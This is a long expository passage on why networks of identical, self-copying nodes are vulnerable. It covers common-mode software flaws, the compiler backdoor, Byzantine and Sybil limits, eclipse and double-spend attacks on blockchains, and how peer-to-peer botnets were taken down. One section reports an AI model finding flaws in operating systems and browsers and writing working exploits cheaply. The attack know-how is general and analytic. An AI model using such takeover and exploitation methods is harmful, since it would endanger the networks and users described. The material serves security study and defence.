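| Four programs, a tenth of the risk shared | 3.7% | 1 in 1,000 |

Running four programs instead of one makes total loss a million times less likely if their flaws are fully independent, but only ten times less likely if they share even a tenth of their risk.

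Networks that replicate by copying software fall in the second row, because each new node inherits its parent's flaws unless the designers prevent this. The cost of breaking into the whole network is then the cost of finding one common-mode flaw plus a small amount per node to deliver the attack, rather than N × c. A larger network is a better target because the attacker spreads the cost of the search over more nodes.

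### The monoculture argument

The best-known version of this argument concerned Microsoft. In September 2003, eight months after Slammer, *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that the dominance of Windows, which then had 94 per cent of US sales of consumer operating systems, endangered society as a whole. According to the report, redundancy (having spares) protects against random faults but is little use against an attack that spreads from machine to machine, because the spares have the same weakness. Limiting such an attack requires different kinds of machines and software, much as a farmer who grows several crops won't lose them all to one blight.

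The report drew some hostile reactions, and Geer lost his job at a security consultancy after it appeared. The report's publisher was a trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft in the antitrust case. In *Monoculture on the Potomac*, Udell (2003) accepted that the monoculture was a security risk but found the paper and the press coverage "strangely unsatisfactory". An introductory note to *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (Geer, 2003) records that others disputed whether software monocultures existed at all.

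There are good practical objections too. Each additional operating system needs people who can configure it and keep it patched, and an organisation that runs three badly may be easier to enter than an organisation that runs one well. The relevant number is also how many nodes share a particular flaw, not market share, and nobody knows that number until someone finds the flaw. Slammer reached only a tiny part of the Windows population because most Windows computers didn't have the database program it attacked. Conversely, two systems with different names can contain the same library, and so the same flaws.

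The intrusion premise still fails. The critics argued about the drawbacks of diversity and where it is missing, but a network of identical copies is a monoculture by any definition.

### Do different programs fail differently?

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs have separate flaws, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence problem. Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million randomly generated test cases.

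The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1 case in 100. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent, and in two cases eight programs failed together. Programmers working separately had made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem, though sometimes the mistakes were different.

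Defenders of the technique objected that professionals with a stricter procedure would do better, and perhaps they would. The experiment shows that multiplying the failure rates together, as in the third row of the table, overstates the benefit of diversity, but it doesn't show that diversity is useless. The tests were also random, whereas an attacker deliberately looks for the difficult cases.

Ethereum is running a similar experiment with real money. Validators, the participants who propose and vote on new blocks of transactions, can choose among several programs written by different teams. On 4 December 2025 nearly all nodes running one of these programs, Prysm, became overloaded. Prysm's own *Mainnet postmortems* traces the fault to votes from nodes that were probably out of sync with the rest of the network. To check such a vote, Prysm recalculated an earlier state of the whole system,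 and some nodes tried to do so more than 700 times at once.

Over about four and a half hours, the network missed 248 of its 1,344 slots for new blocks, or 18.5 per cent, and at the worst point only 75 per cent of validators were voting. Validators lost about 382 ether (Ethereum's currency) in rewards. *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers* (Data Always, 2025) adds that the share of missed slots briefly rose above 30 per cent, but the network never stopped finalising blocks (making them irreversible).

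Other programs kept Ethereum going. The Prysm team notes that a fault in a program with more than a third of the network would have interrupted finalisation, and a fault in a program with more than two-thirds could have finalised an invalid chain. By 12 December a rival program, Lighthouse, may have had over 56 per cent of the network, which the Prysm developers list among the consequences of the incident. The fault may therefore have left the network less diverse.

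An earlier fault looked more like Knight and Leveson's result, because two independently written programs failed on the same unusual input. In May 2023 voting fell to about 40 per cent of validators one day and 30.7 per cent the next, and finalisation stopped for about 25 minutes and then for about an hour. Prysm had only about a third of the network, so it couldn't have caused this alone. Teku was also overloading itself by recalculating old states in response to outdated votes. Lighthouse kept working because its developers had chosen to drop those votes, a choice that the Prysm team thought would have been worse if the network had really split.

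Neither incident involved an attacker. They show how far one fault can reach through a decentralised network and how diversity can contain it, but not that anyone could have used these faults to take control.

### Scrambling every copy

Writing a program several times is expensive, so engineers have looked for ways to make computers vary each copy automatically. In March 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble the layout of its code, and Geer felt "total vindication", according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). This kind of defence puts the parts of a program at different memory addresses on different machines or each time it starts. An exploit that depends on a particular address then works on few machines and usually just crashes the rest.

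That removes some of the shared risk, but not all. If a second flaw lets an attacker read out one address, the attacker can often work out the others. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI model built by Anthropic did this in several attacks on Linux. Scrambling changes where things are in memory but not what the program does, so if a program accepts the wrong password, or exhausts its resources recalculating old states as Prysm did, every scrambled copy will do the same.

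Deliberate differences between copies also complicate Bradley's plan for the lunar factory, in which replicas compare their programs to correct errors. A designer would need a way to tell harmless variation from tampering. Each node could, for instance, keep an unscrambled master copy to check, but the master copies would again be identical and share the same flaws.

### A corrupted copier

Bradley's comparison has a deeper weakness, which Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He used the example of a compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into the binary code that a machine runs. People usually produce a new version of a compiler by running its source code through the old version.

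Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks users' passwords, it adds the attacker's secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice, so the attacker adds a second alteration that makes the compiler insert both alterations into any compiler it compiles. After building one binary this way, the attacker restores the original source code. Anyone who then uses that binary to compile the clean source gets another corrupted compiler, so inspecting the source code will never reveal the problem.

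A network that copies itself can inherit corruption in the same way, and how far the corruption spreads depends on when it enters. If every node makes one copy per generation, one node becomes 1,024 after ten generations. If the first node was corrupt, all 1,024 will be. If just one of the 1,024 is corrupted, it and its descendants will stay at about 0.1 per cent of the network, provided that they copy themselves no faster than the others. Bradley's vote among replicas would catch this later corruption but miss corruption in the first node, because all the copies being compared would agree.

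One defence, demonstrated by the software security researcher David A. Wheeler, is to compile a suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to compile the same source again, and compare the output with the suspect binary. If the process is repeatable and the two binaries differ, something is wrong. The seL4 developers instead check the binary code against the C code, so on some types of processor they no longer have to trust the compiler. Both methods need a tool from outside the suspect line of copies, either a different compiler or a separate proof checker. A network that makes everything it needs from its own copies has such a tool only if its builders supplied it.

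### What AI systems have found

Common-mode flaws matter only if someone finds them, and until recently finding one in well-tested software took an expert weeks or months. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. They gave the model a program's source code and a short prompt asking it to look for a vulnerability, then let it read the code, run experiments and report its findings.

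The oldest of these flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It allowed anyone on the Internet to crash a machine remotely. A thousand attempts at OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. In FFmpeg, a video library that researchers had been testing with random files for years, the model found a 16-year-old flaw, though the researchers thought it would be hard to exploit. It also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the type of program that keeps customers' systems separate in a data centre. The monitor's developers had used a programming language designed to prevent memory errors, but the flaw was in code that had to bypass those protections to communicate with hardware. seL4's unproved assumptions concern a similar area, although the report describes no attack on seL4.

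After a flaw is found, an attacker still has to write an exploit that uses it. On a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits, while the previous model had managed two in several hundred attempts. The 181 exploits worked against a test version without the sandbox that normally contains a hijacked browser process. Mythos Preview failed to turn the virtual machine flaw into a working exploit.

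In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 organisations had used the model on their own software and found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Separately, the company scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had found in these projects and rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6 per cent as real, but only 62.4 per cent as high or critical.

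An outside check makes the results look more modest. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the launch and found 202 fixed flaws out of 26,153 claimed findings. More findings had been withdrawn than fixed. Among the findings that both the model and the software's maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Anthropic claimed 421 fixes on its dashboard, more than twice as many as the ledger contained. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a security vendor that sells rival information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can check these figures against the ledger.

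The data-transfer tool curl is a useful single case because its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, has no product to sell here. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), his blog post, stresses that the model found only one. Of its five reports, three were wrong and one was an ordinary bug. A community effort followed, and the next release of curl fixed 18 flaws, one of them 25 years old, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. All were of medium or low severity. The model had therefore missed some flaws and found nothing disastrous, and a hardened program still had more flaws than its maintainers knew about.

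The totals are therefore shaky, but the evidence for the individual flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg is solid, and an attacker needs only one flaw if every node in a network shares it. If a $20,000 search found a usable flaw in software that 1,000 identical nodes run, the discovery would cost $20 per node, or 20 cents per node if there were 100,000.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain

In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, argues that defenders will win. Its developers fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in one version of the browser. Mozilla says attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months of expert work finding a single flaw that automated tools would miss, while defenders had to find them all. That advantage disappears if machines can find everything that people can, and the number of flaws in a program is finite. The developers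 had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. When both sides search with similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours whoever searches first, and developers can search before they release the code.

The weak point in this argument is the time between finding a flaw and fixing it on every machine. By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, according to its dashboard as cited on the Openwall mailing list (2026). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Many of the reports were only weeks old, so few patches were to be expected, but the company now describes checking and patching as the bottleneck. New code also brings new flaws, and Mozilla concedes that programs written largely by AI could become too complicated for people to understand.

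Patches can help attackers, who study them to learn what was wrong with the old version. Carlini and colleagues found that the model could go from the public record of a fix to a working exploit without human help. One such exploit for Linux took less than a day and cost under $2,000. They expect defenders to gain in the long run but think attackers may do better at first.

For a self-replicating network, the answer depends on whether anyone can still update it. An owner who can patch the nodes benefits from every flaw found early. If the nodes reject all changes, or the owner has lost the signing key, their software stays as it was at release while searching for flaws gets easier every year. If that software includes ordinary open-source components, as almost all software does, other people will keep finding flaws in those components and publishing fixes. An attacker, or a defender trying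 to stop a rogue network, can learn from each fix where to look for a way into nodes that can't install it.

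## Taking over a network by joining it

An attacker who can't break into a network's nodes can often add new ones. A network without an owner, such as Bitcoin, has to reach a common decision from its nodes' reports, some of which may be false. So does Bradley's lunar factory when replicas vote on whose program is correct. The membership premise, that adding nodes gains an attacker nothing because newcomers can pass messages along but can't decide what the network does, therefore doesn't hold for these networks. It is roughly true of a botnet controlled by one signing key.

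### How many liars a network can tolerate

A Byzantine node is one that may do anything, including sending different messages to different nodes. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around a city who communicate only by messenger and must agree on a plan, although some of them are traitors. The problem reduces to one general, the commander, sending an order to the others under two conditions. All honest recipients must do the same thing, and if the commander is honest, they must obey the order.

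Three nodes can't meet these conditions if even one of them lies. Call the commander A and the recipients B and C, and compare two situations:

- A is honest and sends "attack" to both. C lies and tells B that the order was "retreat". B has to attack, because A is honest.
- A is the liar and sends "attack" to B and "retreat" to C. C truthfully tells B that the order was "retreat".

B receives the same two messages in both situations, so it can't tell the situations apart and attacks in both. In the second situation, C receives "retreat" from A and "attack" from B, so by the same reasoning it has to retreat, and the two honest nodes do opposite things.

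Larger networks run into the same obstacle. Suppose that some method let nine nodes cope with three liars. Three nodes could then use it by each playing the parts of three of the nine. A single liar among them would play at most three liars, so the method would also work for three nodes, which is impossible. This argument rules out any network of 3f or fewer nodes with f liars, so agreement requires

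n ≥ 3f + 1.

With f = 3, the network needs ten nodes.

That number is also sufficient. With four nodes and one liar, the three recipients tell each other what the commander sent and follow the majority. If one recipient lies, each honest recipient still has two true reports against one false one. If the commander lies, all three recipients are honest and end up with the same three reports, so they make the same decision. With ten nodes and three liars, the recipients need more rounds to pass on each other's reports, and the method in the paper takes 3,609 messages to settle one order. Later methods need far fewer.

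If nodes sign their messages and pass on the signed originals, C can no longer misreport A's order, because it can't produce A's signature on "retreat". If A signs two different orders, B and C compare them, see that A is lying and follow the same default order. Lamport and colleagues proved that honest nodes can then agree no matter how many of the others lie.

But the proof assumes that every message from an honest node arrives and that a node can tell when one is missing. On the Internet, a silent node may just be slow. If f of n nodes might never answer, the others can wait for only n − f answers before they act. With ten nodes, of which three may be dishonest, each decision requires seven answers, and any two groups of seven share at least four nodes. At least one of those four is honest and won't support two contradictory decisions. With nine nodes, of which three may still be dishonest,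 two groups of six could share only the three dishonest ones. The limit of one third therefore applies even with signatures, which is why a third was also the critical share in Ethereum's software faults.

Honest nodes can also agree on a wrong decision. If the "commander" is a broken sensor, these methods only ensure that all honest nodes act on the same wrong reading.

### One attacker under many names

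These thresholds count nodes, but a node knows the others only by their names or keys. A network with 1,000 honest nodes can tolerate 499 liars. An attacker who joins 500 times makes up a third of the 1,500 members, and if joining is free, one computer may be enough to do this. Signatures don't prevent it because anyone can create any number of signing keys. Douceur named this kind of attack in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and asked how a node could establish that two strangers on a network are different entities.

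If there is no authority to ask, the node can test the strangers itself. The test has to require work that one machine can't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles before a short deadline. Douceur proved that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can still pass as ρ members. If a network admits ordinary phones, somebody with the computing power of 10,000 phones can join 10,000 times. The node also has to test all applicants at once. Otherwise the attacker can pass under one name and then reuse the same machine to pass under another. In a storage test, each member has to keep a large file, and the node requests random excerpts from it. This test can continue after admission, but it fills the members' disks with test data.

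The node can also accept strangers that existing members vouch for. If a stranger needs ten members to vouch for it, ten corrupt members can admit an unlimited number of false identities. Even one weak attacker can gain extra identities unless all members run their tests at the same time. The attacker can pass the tests of ten honest members under one name, then repeat this with ten others under a new name, and so on, collecting 100 identities from 1,000 honest members.

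To keep false identities out, a network would therefore need members with nearly equal resources, tests of all members at the same time, and more members vouching for each newcomer than there are corrupt members. Douceur's results about each method are proofs, but his claim that no large network can meet these conditions is a judgement. That judgement is hard to dispute for a network that includes both phones and data centres, because their resources are so unequal.

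Replication makes the problem worse, because legitimate nodes create new members all the time. If a parent's word is enough to admit its copies, a single captured node can admit any number of false ones. The attacker may not even need false nodes if the captured node's line replicates faster than the others. Suppose that a network has filled all its hosts with 1,024 nodes, one of them corrupt, and that the corrupt line leaves one and a half times as many copies per generation as the others. Unless it dies out early by chance, it makes up more than a third of the network after 16 generations and more than half after 18. Once it has a majority, Bradley's vote among replicas would change honest programs to match the corrupt one.

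### Open or vetted membership

A trusted authority can prevent Sybil attacks by giving each member one certificate. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes this as the only approach that could eliminate the attacks completely. About half of the papers the survey covers either recommend certification or leave the problem unsolved. The survey also notes that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that nobody gets two certificates.

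The authority is also a point of control. Anyone who steals its key, bribes its staff or obtains a court order can admit as many nodes as they want or exclude honest ones. A designer can split the job among several organisations, for instance by requiring five out of seven to approve each newcomer. This makes the authority harder to take over, but five known organisations are still an easier target than thousands of anonymous nodes.

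Some networks depend implicitly on an authority. Douceur mentions a storage system that identified each node partly by its Internet address. This limited false identities only because ICANN, which coordinates Internet addresses, and the bodies below it hand them out sparingly. A change in how computers obtain addresses, made for unrelated reasons, could remove the protection.

A designer therefore has to choose between letting the adversary in and creating an authority that the adversary can capture. Several proposals try to avoid this choice.

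In a web of trust, members vouch for people they know. This can work among people who meet in person, but software has to rely on vouchers from other software, so Douceur's result about corrupt vouchers applies. Reputation systems instead give more weight to nodes that have behaved well for a long time. An attacker can run many well-behaved nodes and misuse them later, so reputation mostly delays the attack. It delays honest newcomers just as long, and most nodes in a fast-replicating network are newcomers.

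Proof of work, which Bitcoin uses, allocates influence by computing power rather than by number of members. Participants called miners compete to solve a puzzle much like Douceur's, and the winner adds the next block to the ledger. An attacker with 1 per cent of the computing power wins about 1 per cent of the blocks, whether under one name or a million. Miners have to keep spending money on hardware and electricity, and anyone who can afford to do so can gain influence.

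Proof of stake, which Ethereum now uses, weights votes by how much of the currency each participant has deposited. It needs far less electricity, and the network can confiscate the deposits of participants it catches cheating. But control goes to whoever holds the most, and many holders hand their coins to a pool that votes for them. *FlexiChain 2.0* (2023) points out that if five pools held a majority, they could control such a network without any technical attack.

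Both methods base influence on ownership of a scarce resource rather than on identity. This prevents free false identities, but a rich participant or a coalition can still take over the network. In July 2014, according to *Exploring the Attack Surface of Blockchain* (2019), the mining pool GHash.IO had over 51 per cent of Bitcoin's computing power for a day. A pool combines the machines of many miners and shares out the rewards, so a single pool controlled thousands of separately owned machines.

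### Surrounding one node

An attacker who can't overpower the whole network may still be able to control all the information that one node receives. In an eclipse attack, all the victim's connections lead to the attacker's nodes. Heilman, Kendler and colleagues (2015), in *Eclipse Attacks on Bitcoin’s Peer-to-Peer Network*, showed that anyone with enough Internet addresses could do this to a Bitcoin node, and tested the attack on live nodes.

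A Bitcoin node made eight outgoing connections and accepted up to 116 incoming ones, according to Heilman (2019), in *Bitcoin network partitioning & network-level privacy attacks*. An attacker can use up the incoming connections by connecting to the node. The node chooses its outgoing connections from a list of addresses it has heard of. If the attacker controls half of the usable addresses on that list, the chance that all eight connections go to the attacker is 0.5^8, or about 0.4 per cent. If the attacker controls 90 per cent, the chance is 0.9^8, or 43 per cent. The size of the network hardly matters, because the node chooses only from its own list. Defenders exploit the same weakness in the peer lists of botnets.

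An eclipsed node still rejects invalid blocks, as *Attacking Bitcoin* (2022) notes, but the attacker can feed it a valid branch of the ledger that the rest of the network has abandoned or never seen. A merchant might then see a payment that exists only on that branch. Producing such a branch takes computing power. An attacker with a tenth of the network's power would find a block about every 100 minutes instead of every ten, and an attentive merchant might notice the delay.

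Eclipsing miners lowers the computing power an attacker needs for a takeover. Suppose an attacker has 30 per cent of the computing power and cuts off miners who have another 45 per cent. Only 25 per cent is left to oppose the attacker on the main network. *A Survey on Ethereum Systems Security* (2019) describes a related attack that temporarily splits the miners into groups of similar strength. With the groups so evenly matched, the attacker needs little power to decide which group's branch wins when they reconnect.

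Designers can make eclipse attacks harder without vetting anyone. Heilman and colleagues proposed countermeasures modelled on botnets, whose builders face the same problem. On 9 January 2018, researchers told Ethereum's developers about an eclipse weakness they had found, and the developers fixed it in a new version of Geth, a widely used Ethereum program, according to Bitcoin Magazine. These repairs raise the number of addresses an attacker needs, but members of an open network still have to learn about each other from strangers.

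### Catching up from behind

In Bitcoin and similar networks, nodes accept the branch of the ledger with the most computational work, which is normally the longest. A miner can therefore reverse a payment by secretly building a longer branch that leaves it out. To double-spend, an attacker can send coins to an exchange, swap them for another currency, withdraw that currency, and then publish a branch in which the coins never reached the exchange. A reorganisation occurs when nodes drop blocks in favour of another branch.

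Let q be the attacker's share of the computing power and p = 1 − q the honest share. Suppose that the attacker is one block behind, and let a be the chance of ever catching up. With probability q the attacker finds the next block and draws level. With probability p the honest miners find it, and the attacker then has to make up one block twice, which has probability a². So

a = q + p × a².

This equation has two solutions, a = 1 and a = q/p. The second applies when q is below one half. An attacker who is z blocks behind has to make up one block z times, so the chance of ever catching up is (q/p)^z. When q reaches one half, the attacker is certain to catch up eventually.

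| Attacker's share of computing power | 1 block behind | 6 blocks behind | 20 blocks behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 0.0002% | practically zero |
| 30% | 43% | 0.6% | 0.000004% |
| 40% | 67% | 8.8% | 0.03% |
| 45% | 82% | 30% | 1.8% |
| 50% or more | certain | certain | certain |

Merchants often wait for six blocks before they treat a payment as final. This is less safe than the 0.6 per cent in the table suggests, because that figure assumes the attacker starts six blocks behind. An attacker with 30 per cent of the power usually finds two or three blocks in secret while the honest miners find six. Nakamoto's paper on Bitcoin gives an approximation that includes this head start, and it puts the attacker's chance of catching up at about 13 per cent.

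Waiting longer helps against any attacker with less than half the network's computing power, and it makes a failed attack more expensive. *Bitcoin and Blockchain* (2019) calculated the expected profit from double-spending five bitcoins and found that such an attacker eventually loses money as the attack goes on, while one with half or more always makes a profit.

### Ethereum Classic

Attackers have taken over real networks this way. The best-known victim is Ethereum Classic, a much smaller relative of Ethereum. In January 2019 someone reorganised more than 100 of its blocks. ITPro's *Coinbase halts trading of Ethereum Classic after attack* reports that the exchange Coinbase first counted 88,500 double-spent coins and then raised the total to 219,500, worth about $1.1 million. According to *A Survey on Ethereum Systems Security*, the attack was affordable because a falling price had driven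 miners away and online services rented out computing power by the hour.

It happened again in 2020. Attackers double-spent about 800,000 coins ($5.8 million) on 31 July and about 460,000 ($3.2 million) on 5 August, according to Coinbase figures quoted by Crowdfund Insider. The August attack removed some 4,000 blocks, according to *FlexiChain 2.0*. At about 13 seconds a block, that is more than half a day of the network's history.

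Coinbase noticed the July attack because some of its nodes showed different blocks from the rest. In Cryptohopper's *Coinbase’s perspective on the recent Ethereum Classic (ETC) double spend incidents* (2020), Coinbase explains that these nodes ran a program in a mode that stores less history. The attack therefore also split the network by software. The differences in software helped reveal the attack but left users unsure which ledger was valid.

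Coinbase then began waiting about two weeks before accepting Ethereum Classic deposits, according to ForkLog's *Coinbase raises Ethereum Classic deposit-confirmation time to two weeks*. This was probably a sensible defence, but such a long wait makes a payment system much less useful.

Other small currencies had the same problem. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (2020) reports 18 double-spends on four currencies between July 2019 and February 2020, found by a tracker that monitored 20 networks thought to be vulnerable. Four of the 18 looked like counterattacks, in which a victim tries to restore the original branch by outmining the thief. According to the paper, thieves have taken far more through stolen keys and ransomware than through double-spending, so joining the network is often not the easiest way to steal from its users.

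### Why larger networks cost more to attack

The economist Eric Budish explains what it takes to deter a majority attack. As Budish (2025), in *Trust at Scale*, argues, competition pushes the miners' spending up to about what they earn. Call this R dollars an hour. An attacker has to match that spending for the t hours that the attack lasts, at a cost of about R × t. To deter a theft worth V dollars, the network therefore needs

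R × t > V, or R > V/t.

If a ten-hour attack could bring in $1 billion, miners would have to earn more than $100 million an hour to deter it, including all the hours when nobody attacks. Protecting twice as much value costs twice as much. By contrast, a slightly longer key makes a signature enormously harder to forge with almost no extra computation. Coinbase's two-week wait helped because it increased t in the formula. An attack costs less than R × t if the attacker's branch wins, because the attacker then collects the mining rewards.

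Nobody is known to have succeeded in a majority attack on Bitcoin. In 2019, MIT Technology Review's *Once hailed as unhackable, blockchains are now getting hacked* cited an estimate that renting enough mining power would cost more than $260,000 an hour. That is less than the two thefts from Ethereum Classic brought in, so rental cost alone can't explain the lack of known successful attacks. It is also doubtful that anyone had that much suitable hardware to rent. Budish (2019), in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain*, stresses that Bitcoin mining machines have no other use. Someone who bought enough of them to attack Bitcoin could destroy the machines' value. That risk would do little to deter an attacker who wants to harm the network and doesn't care about the money.

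A later version of Budish's paper limits the argument to trust without support from the law. If the police can find and prosecute the attacker, the network can stay secure with lower rewards, but it then relies on legal enforcement, which its design was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Monero and the Qubic pool

In August 2025 Qubic, a blockchain project with its own mining pool, announced a "51% takeover" of Monero, a currency designed for privacy. Qubic sold the Monero it mined and used the proceeds to support its own currency and pay its miners bonuses, in effect paying people to join its network so that it could take over Monero's.

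Lee and Kim (2025) checked the claim in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*. Monero hides who mined a block, but Qubic later published keys that identified its rewards, and members of the Monero community had recorded its traffic. Lee and Kim attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks to Qubic, or 23.4 per cent. Its share approached or exceeded half in a few single hours but never reached 51 per cent over any full day or week.

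Qubic did considerable damage without a lasting majority. ForkLog's *Monero Experiences Largest Block Reorganisation in 12 Years* reports that a reorganisation on 14 September removed 18 blocks and invalidated 117 transactions after Qubic released a hidden branch longer than the public one. Two days later, Oramas (2025) cautioned in *Monero Jumps 7% Despite 18-Block Reorg and Security Concerns* that nobody had officially confirmed Qubic's responsibility.

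Holding back blocks in this way is called selfish mining. A miner who finds a block keeps it secret and works on the next one while everyone else wastes effort on the one already found. When the others start to catch up, the miner publishes the secret blocks and makes theirs worthless. The miner risks the others publishing first. If the others win every tie, the standard formula for selfish mining shows that the miner gains only with more than a third of the network's computing power.

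In the ten periods when Qubic seemed to be doing this, it had about 28 per cent of the mining power and almost always lost ties in which other miners found the deciding block. Over those periods and the gaps that followed them, it earned 11,045 blocks, 4.0 per cent fewer than honest mining would have brought. Between the start of August and the middle of October, Monero's price fell by 1.0 per cent and that of Qubic's own currency by 43.2 per cent. Lee and Kim acknowledge that the publicity may still have been worth something to Qubic.

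The Monero community fought back by joining Qubic's network. Volunteers connected their own observation nodes, reconstructed hidden blocks from the traffic and tried to publish them before Qubic did. Qubic encrypted its messages, but observers reported recovering the first key. Qubic then changed its keys repeatedly, sent its traffic through a few dispatching points and left transactions out of the data it shared with its miners. Nobody can tell how much the volunteers affected the outcome, and this account comes mainly from them. But Qubic had to choose between open and vetted membership, and it kept the volunteers out by making its network more centralised.

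### The limits of a majority

Even a lasting majority of computing power gives limited control. Its holder can reverse recent transactions, block new ones and change their order. For as long as the majority lasts, the holder can censor a person completely by leaving out that person's payments and refusing to build on any block that contains them.

A majority can't spend other people's coins, because it can't forge their signatures. It can't award itself extra coins either, because every full node checks each block against the rules and rejects any block that breaks them, no matter how much work went into it. The majority could carry on under new rules, but only with the people who agreed to run the new software. These limits protect only users whose nodes check the blocks. A wallet that just follows the branch with the most work, as many phone wallets do, might accept an invalid one.

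In a botnet with signed commands, someone who ran 99 per cent of the nodes would still need the operator's key to issue a command, but could block most messages between the remaining nodes.

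## How peer-to-peer botnets have been taken down

Defenders have taken down several peer-to-peer botnets by joining them through the botnet's own protocol, identifying the machines that belong to it, and cutting those machines off from each other and from the operator. If the botnet uses signed commands, defenders can't issue their own, but they can still block communication between nodes without the operator's signing key.

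### Peer lists, crawlers and sensors

Each node in a peer-to-peer botnet keeps a peer list of other nodes it can contact. It regularly checks whether those nodes are online, requests new commands from them and exchanges addresses with them. There is no central server, so a node that loses every working entry on its list is cut off from the botnet unless its software has a backup way to reconnect.

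Most home and office computers are behind a router or firewall that lets them open connections to other machines but blocks incoming connections. A peer-to-peer botnet therefore depends on a minority of publicly reachable machines to pass commands on to the rest.

Defenders can find a botnet's members with a crawler or a sensor. A crawler requests one node's peer list, then requests the list of every node on it, and repeats this until it finds no new addresses. A sensor is a node run by the defenders, who spread its address until it is on many peer lists and then record every machine that contacts it. Crawlers map the links between nodes but can query only publicly reachable machines. Sensors also record machines behind routers, though they reveal little about those links.

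Rossow and colleagues used both methods for 24 hours on a weekday in November 2012. They crawled eleven active botnets from four families, Zeus, Sality, ZeroAccess and Kelihos, and put sensors into seven of them. They placed the sensors three weeks before the count so that they would become widely known among the bots. The table gives the number of Internet addresses for those seven botnets. The ZeroAccess row adds the counts from four separate networks, so it may include some addresses twice.

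| Botnet | Found by crawler | Answered crawler | Contacted sensor | Sensor count per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sality, version 3 | 22,351 | 8,244 | 912,090 | 111 |
| Sality, version 4 | 2,113 | 846 | 95,809 | 113 |
| ZeroAccess, version 2 | 1,154,329 | 278,531 | 1,403,749 | 5 |
| Zeus | 63,976 | 8,306 | 193,495 | 23 |

The gap is widest for Sality because its nodes gave out only one address at a time, and only addresses of publicly reachable machines. ZeroAccess nodes passed on addresses of all kinds, so a crawler could learn of many more. An estimate of Sality's size based on the machines that answered a crawler would have been off by a factor of more than 100.

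The small number of answers also suggests that perhaps one Sality node in a hundred connected all the others, although the crawler probably missed some publicly reachable nodes. The removal premise, that no small set of nodes matters to the whole, was hardly true of Sality, though its backbone still consisted of thousands of computers.

The overlap between the two methods gives a rough check on how many machines the sensor missed. Of the 8,244 addresses in Sality's version 3 that answered the crawler, 7,508 (91 per cent) also contacted the sensor. If the sensor caught the same share of all addresses, its count of 912,090 that day implies a true total of about a million. This estimate would be too low if machines behind routers were less likely to learn about the sensor.

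One infected machine can have several addresses, however, because many Internet providers change their customers' addresses and laptops move between networks. Zeus gave each infected machine a fixed identifier, so Rossow and colleagues could compare the two counts. In 24 hours, the sensor recorded 193,495 Zeus addresses but only about 140,000 identifiers, so counting addresses inflated the total by nearly 40 per cent. Nearly a fifth of the machines used more than one address in that time.

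The botnets' membership also kept changing. Over six weeks, the researchers saw up to 25,000 new Zeus infections a day, so any list of nodes was out of date before they finished it. Zeus slowed crawlers by blocking addresses that sent too many requests. Researchers could still count the machines in every botnet, though some botnets made the count less accurate.

### What signatures protect

Rossow and colleagues trace the attacks on these botnets to two weaknesses they call intrinsic. A peer-to-peer botnet needs its nodes to cooperate, and the nodes can't authenticate each other without a central authority. The combination helps defenders because a node that ignored unfamiliar nodes to avoid false information would also never learn about new ones, and its peer list would run out as old nodes disappeared.

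Encryption didn't solve this problem. Eleven of the twelve botnet variants the study compared encrypted their messages, but in every case researchers could recover the method and the keys by reverse-engineering the malware. A node that has to read encrypted messages must have the means to decrypt them, so anyone who captures the node gets those means too.

Signatures worked much better, since a node needs only the public key to check a command. All the botnets active in 2012 signed their commands with RSA, and the study found that this gave real protection against forgery. Storm, an earlier botnet, didn't use signatures, and in 2008 researchers showed that anyone could run any program they chose on its machines.

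Signatures did not fully protect these botnets. The first version of ZeroAccess used a 512-bit key, a size that mathematicians first factored in 1999. That version, Zeus and the older Nugache were also vulnerable to replays, in which somebody records a genuine command and sends it again later. A replay passes the signature check because the operator signed the original command, but it can only repeat old commands.

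Signatures protect a botnet's commands but not its peer lists. An operator can sign a command once and let the nodes pass it along. Peer lists change whenever someone switches a computer on or off, so the nodes have to update them among themselves, using information from machines they cannot vet.

### Replacing links or cutting them

Sinkholing exploits this gap. Defenders try to leave every infected machine with at least one sinkhole on its peer list and no other publicly reachable node. Rossow and colleagues describe three steps. Defenders first advertise their sinkholes to as many nodes as possible. They then remove or spoil the other entries on the peer lists. Finally, they make sure no backup channel can restore contact. If all three steps succeed, the botnet becomes a centralised network with the defenders' sinkholes at its centre.

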